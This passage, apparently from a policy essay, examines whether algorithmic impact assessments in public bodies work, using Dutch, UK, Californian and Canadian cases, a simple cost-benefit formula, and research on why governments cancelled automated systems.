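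Heerma's point about compulsion is plausible, because the sessions depend on staff admitting that their own work may be unfair, and people who have to attend may say as little as possible. However, the bodies that volunteer are probably the ones already worried about discrimination. The Netherlands has more than 340 municipalities, so even if all 40 users had been municipalities, almost nine in ten would not have taken part. The budget is also small next to the €61 million that the government set aside in 2024 to repay students whom DUO had treated unfairly. A reasonable compromise would be to require the test only for bodies that select people for fraud checks.

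### National policy and local councils in the UK

A compulsory test would still need people who could carry it out. Lyu and colleagues held their interviews between June and August 2025, with special educational needs as their main case. They found that national guidance often did not reach the staff who needed it. One participant said their organisation's AI policy was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

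Councils already have to assess how some projects affect data protection and equality, and the participants valued these assessments. But one said that best practice is "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". According to government figures that another participant cited, only 2% of local public sector staff work in digital and data roles, compared with 6% across the public sector. A small council can fill in the same form as a large one but learn much less from it if none of its staff can question a supplier's claims.

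Staff also use AI that nobody has assessed. Participants described colleagues secretly pasting sensitive case notes into public chatbots, despite national guidance against it. In one near miss, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and it produced something completely different. If she hadn't noticed, the person might have received the wrong care plan. Rules that apply only when a public body decides to buy or launch a system can't catch this, because nobody makes such a decision. Giving staff an approved tool that is safe and easy to use would probably help more than requiring another form.

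The study's participants came through professional contacts and their recommendations, so it can't show how common these problems are. But it does explain how a council can have several national frameworks and still lack a working check.

### Do assessments become form-filling?

Governments have decades of experience assessing new regulations, environmental plans and health effects. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviewed research on these assessments and found that officials often do the minimum and start late. The OECD, for example, found that Dutch officials tended to complete their regulatory assessments late in the policy process, when there was little room to consider alternatives. Much of the critical evidence comes from academic journals, which may pay more attention to failures. These were not assessments of software, but the pressures are similar, since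 a manager who has announced a launch date has little reason to look for problems.

HMRC's equality assessment has a subtler fault. It gave the number of eligible families HMRC would trouble as a share of all recipients. That figure was accurate, but if the form had required the share of flagged families who would be eligible, the trial's result would have been hard to ignore.

Even a good assessment achieves little if nobody acts on it. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Meg Young and Tamara Kneese (2025) studied a pilot of computer vision (software that interprets images) in San José, California. A front-page article revealed the project while residents were still helping to assess it. Young and Kneese think the most important question is how organisations respond to the evidence.

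A little arithmetic supports them. Let *b* be the share of planned systems that would do serious harm, *s* the share of those that assessments detect, *a* the share of detected ones that the agency then stops or repairs, *L* the harm avoided each time and *K* the cost of an assessment. The average gain per assessment is

$$b\,s\,a\,L-K$$

Suppose that 5% of systems would each do £10 million of harm, assessments detect 60% of these, and each assessment costs £50,000. If agencies act on half of the warnings, the average gain is £100,000. If they act on only a tenth, each assessment loses £20,000, although the assessors' work is just as good. (The sum leaves out useful systems that an assessment delays or wrongly blocks.)

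The objection is therefore strong against a form that the project team completes alone shortly before launch, but weaker against an assessment that includes a trial, an error-rate threshold (which HMRC never set) and a person with the power to refuse.

### What stopped cancelled systems

Another way to judge assessments is to study why governments abandoned systems. *Automating Public Services* (Joanna Redden and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, usually for more than one reason. Agencies often doubted that a system worked well enough, but campaigns, press investigations and lawsuits also played a large part. Many of the systems were already affecting people when they were stopped.

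The cases whose details are known fit this fairly well. A court ended SyRI after campaigners sued, and court cases ended Robodebt's averaging after the tribunal's private rulings had not stopped it. Amsterdam itself stopped Smart Check after the disappointing pilot. The city could compare the pilot's results with its own aims, and an official with the power to stop the project acted on them.

This doesn't prove that assessments are useless. Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled systems without a matching group of surviving ones, so their research can't show how much any one factor raises the chance of cancellation. It is also likely to miss the cases where an assessment worked best, because if an official drops a plan after reading a draft assessment, there may be no system for a court to strike down or a journalist to investigate.

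Canada could make some of these cases visible with little extra work. Departments already complete the questionnaire at the design stage, but they have to publish only the final results, before launch. If they also published the early version for projects they later abandoned, with a sentence explaining why, researchers could count how often an assessment had led a department to abandon a project.
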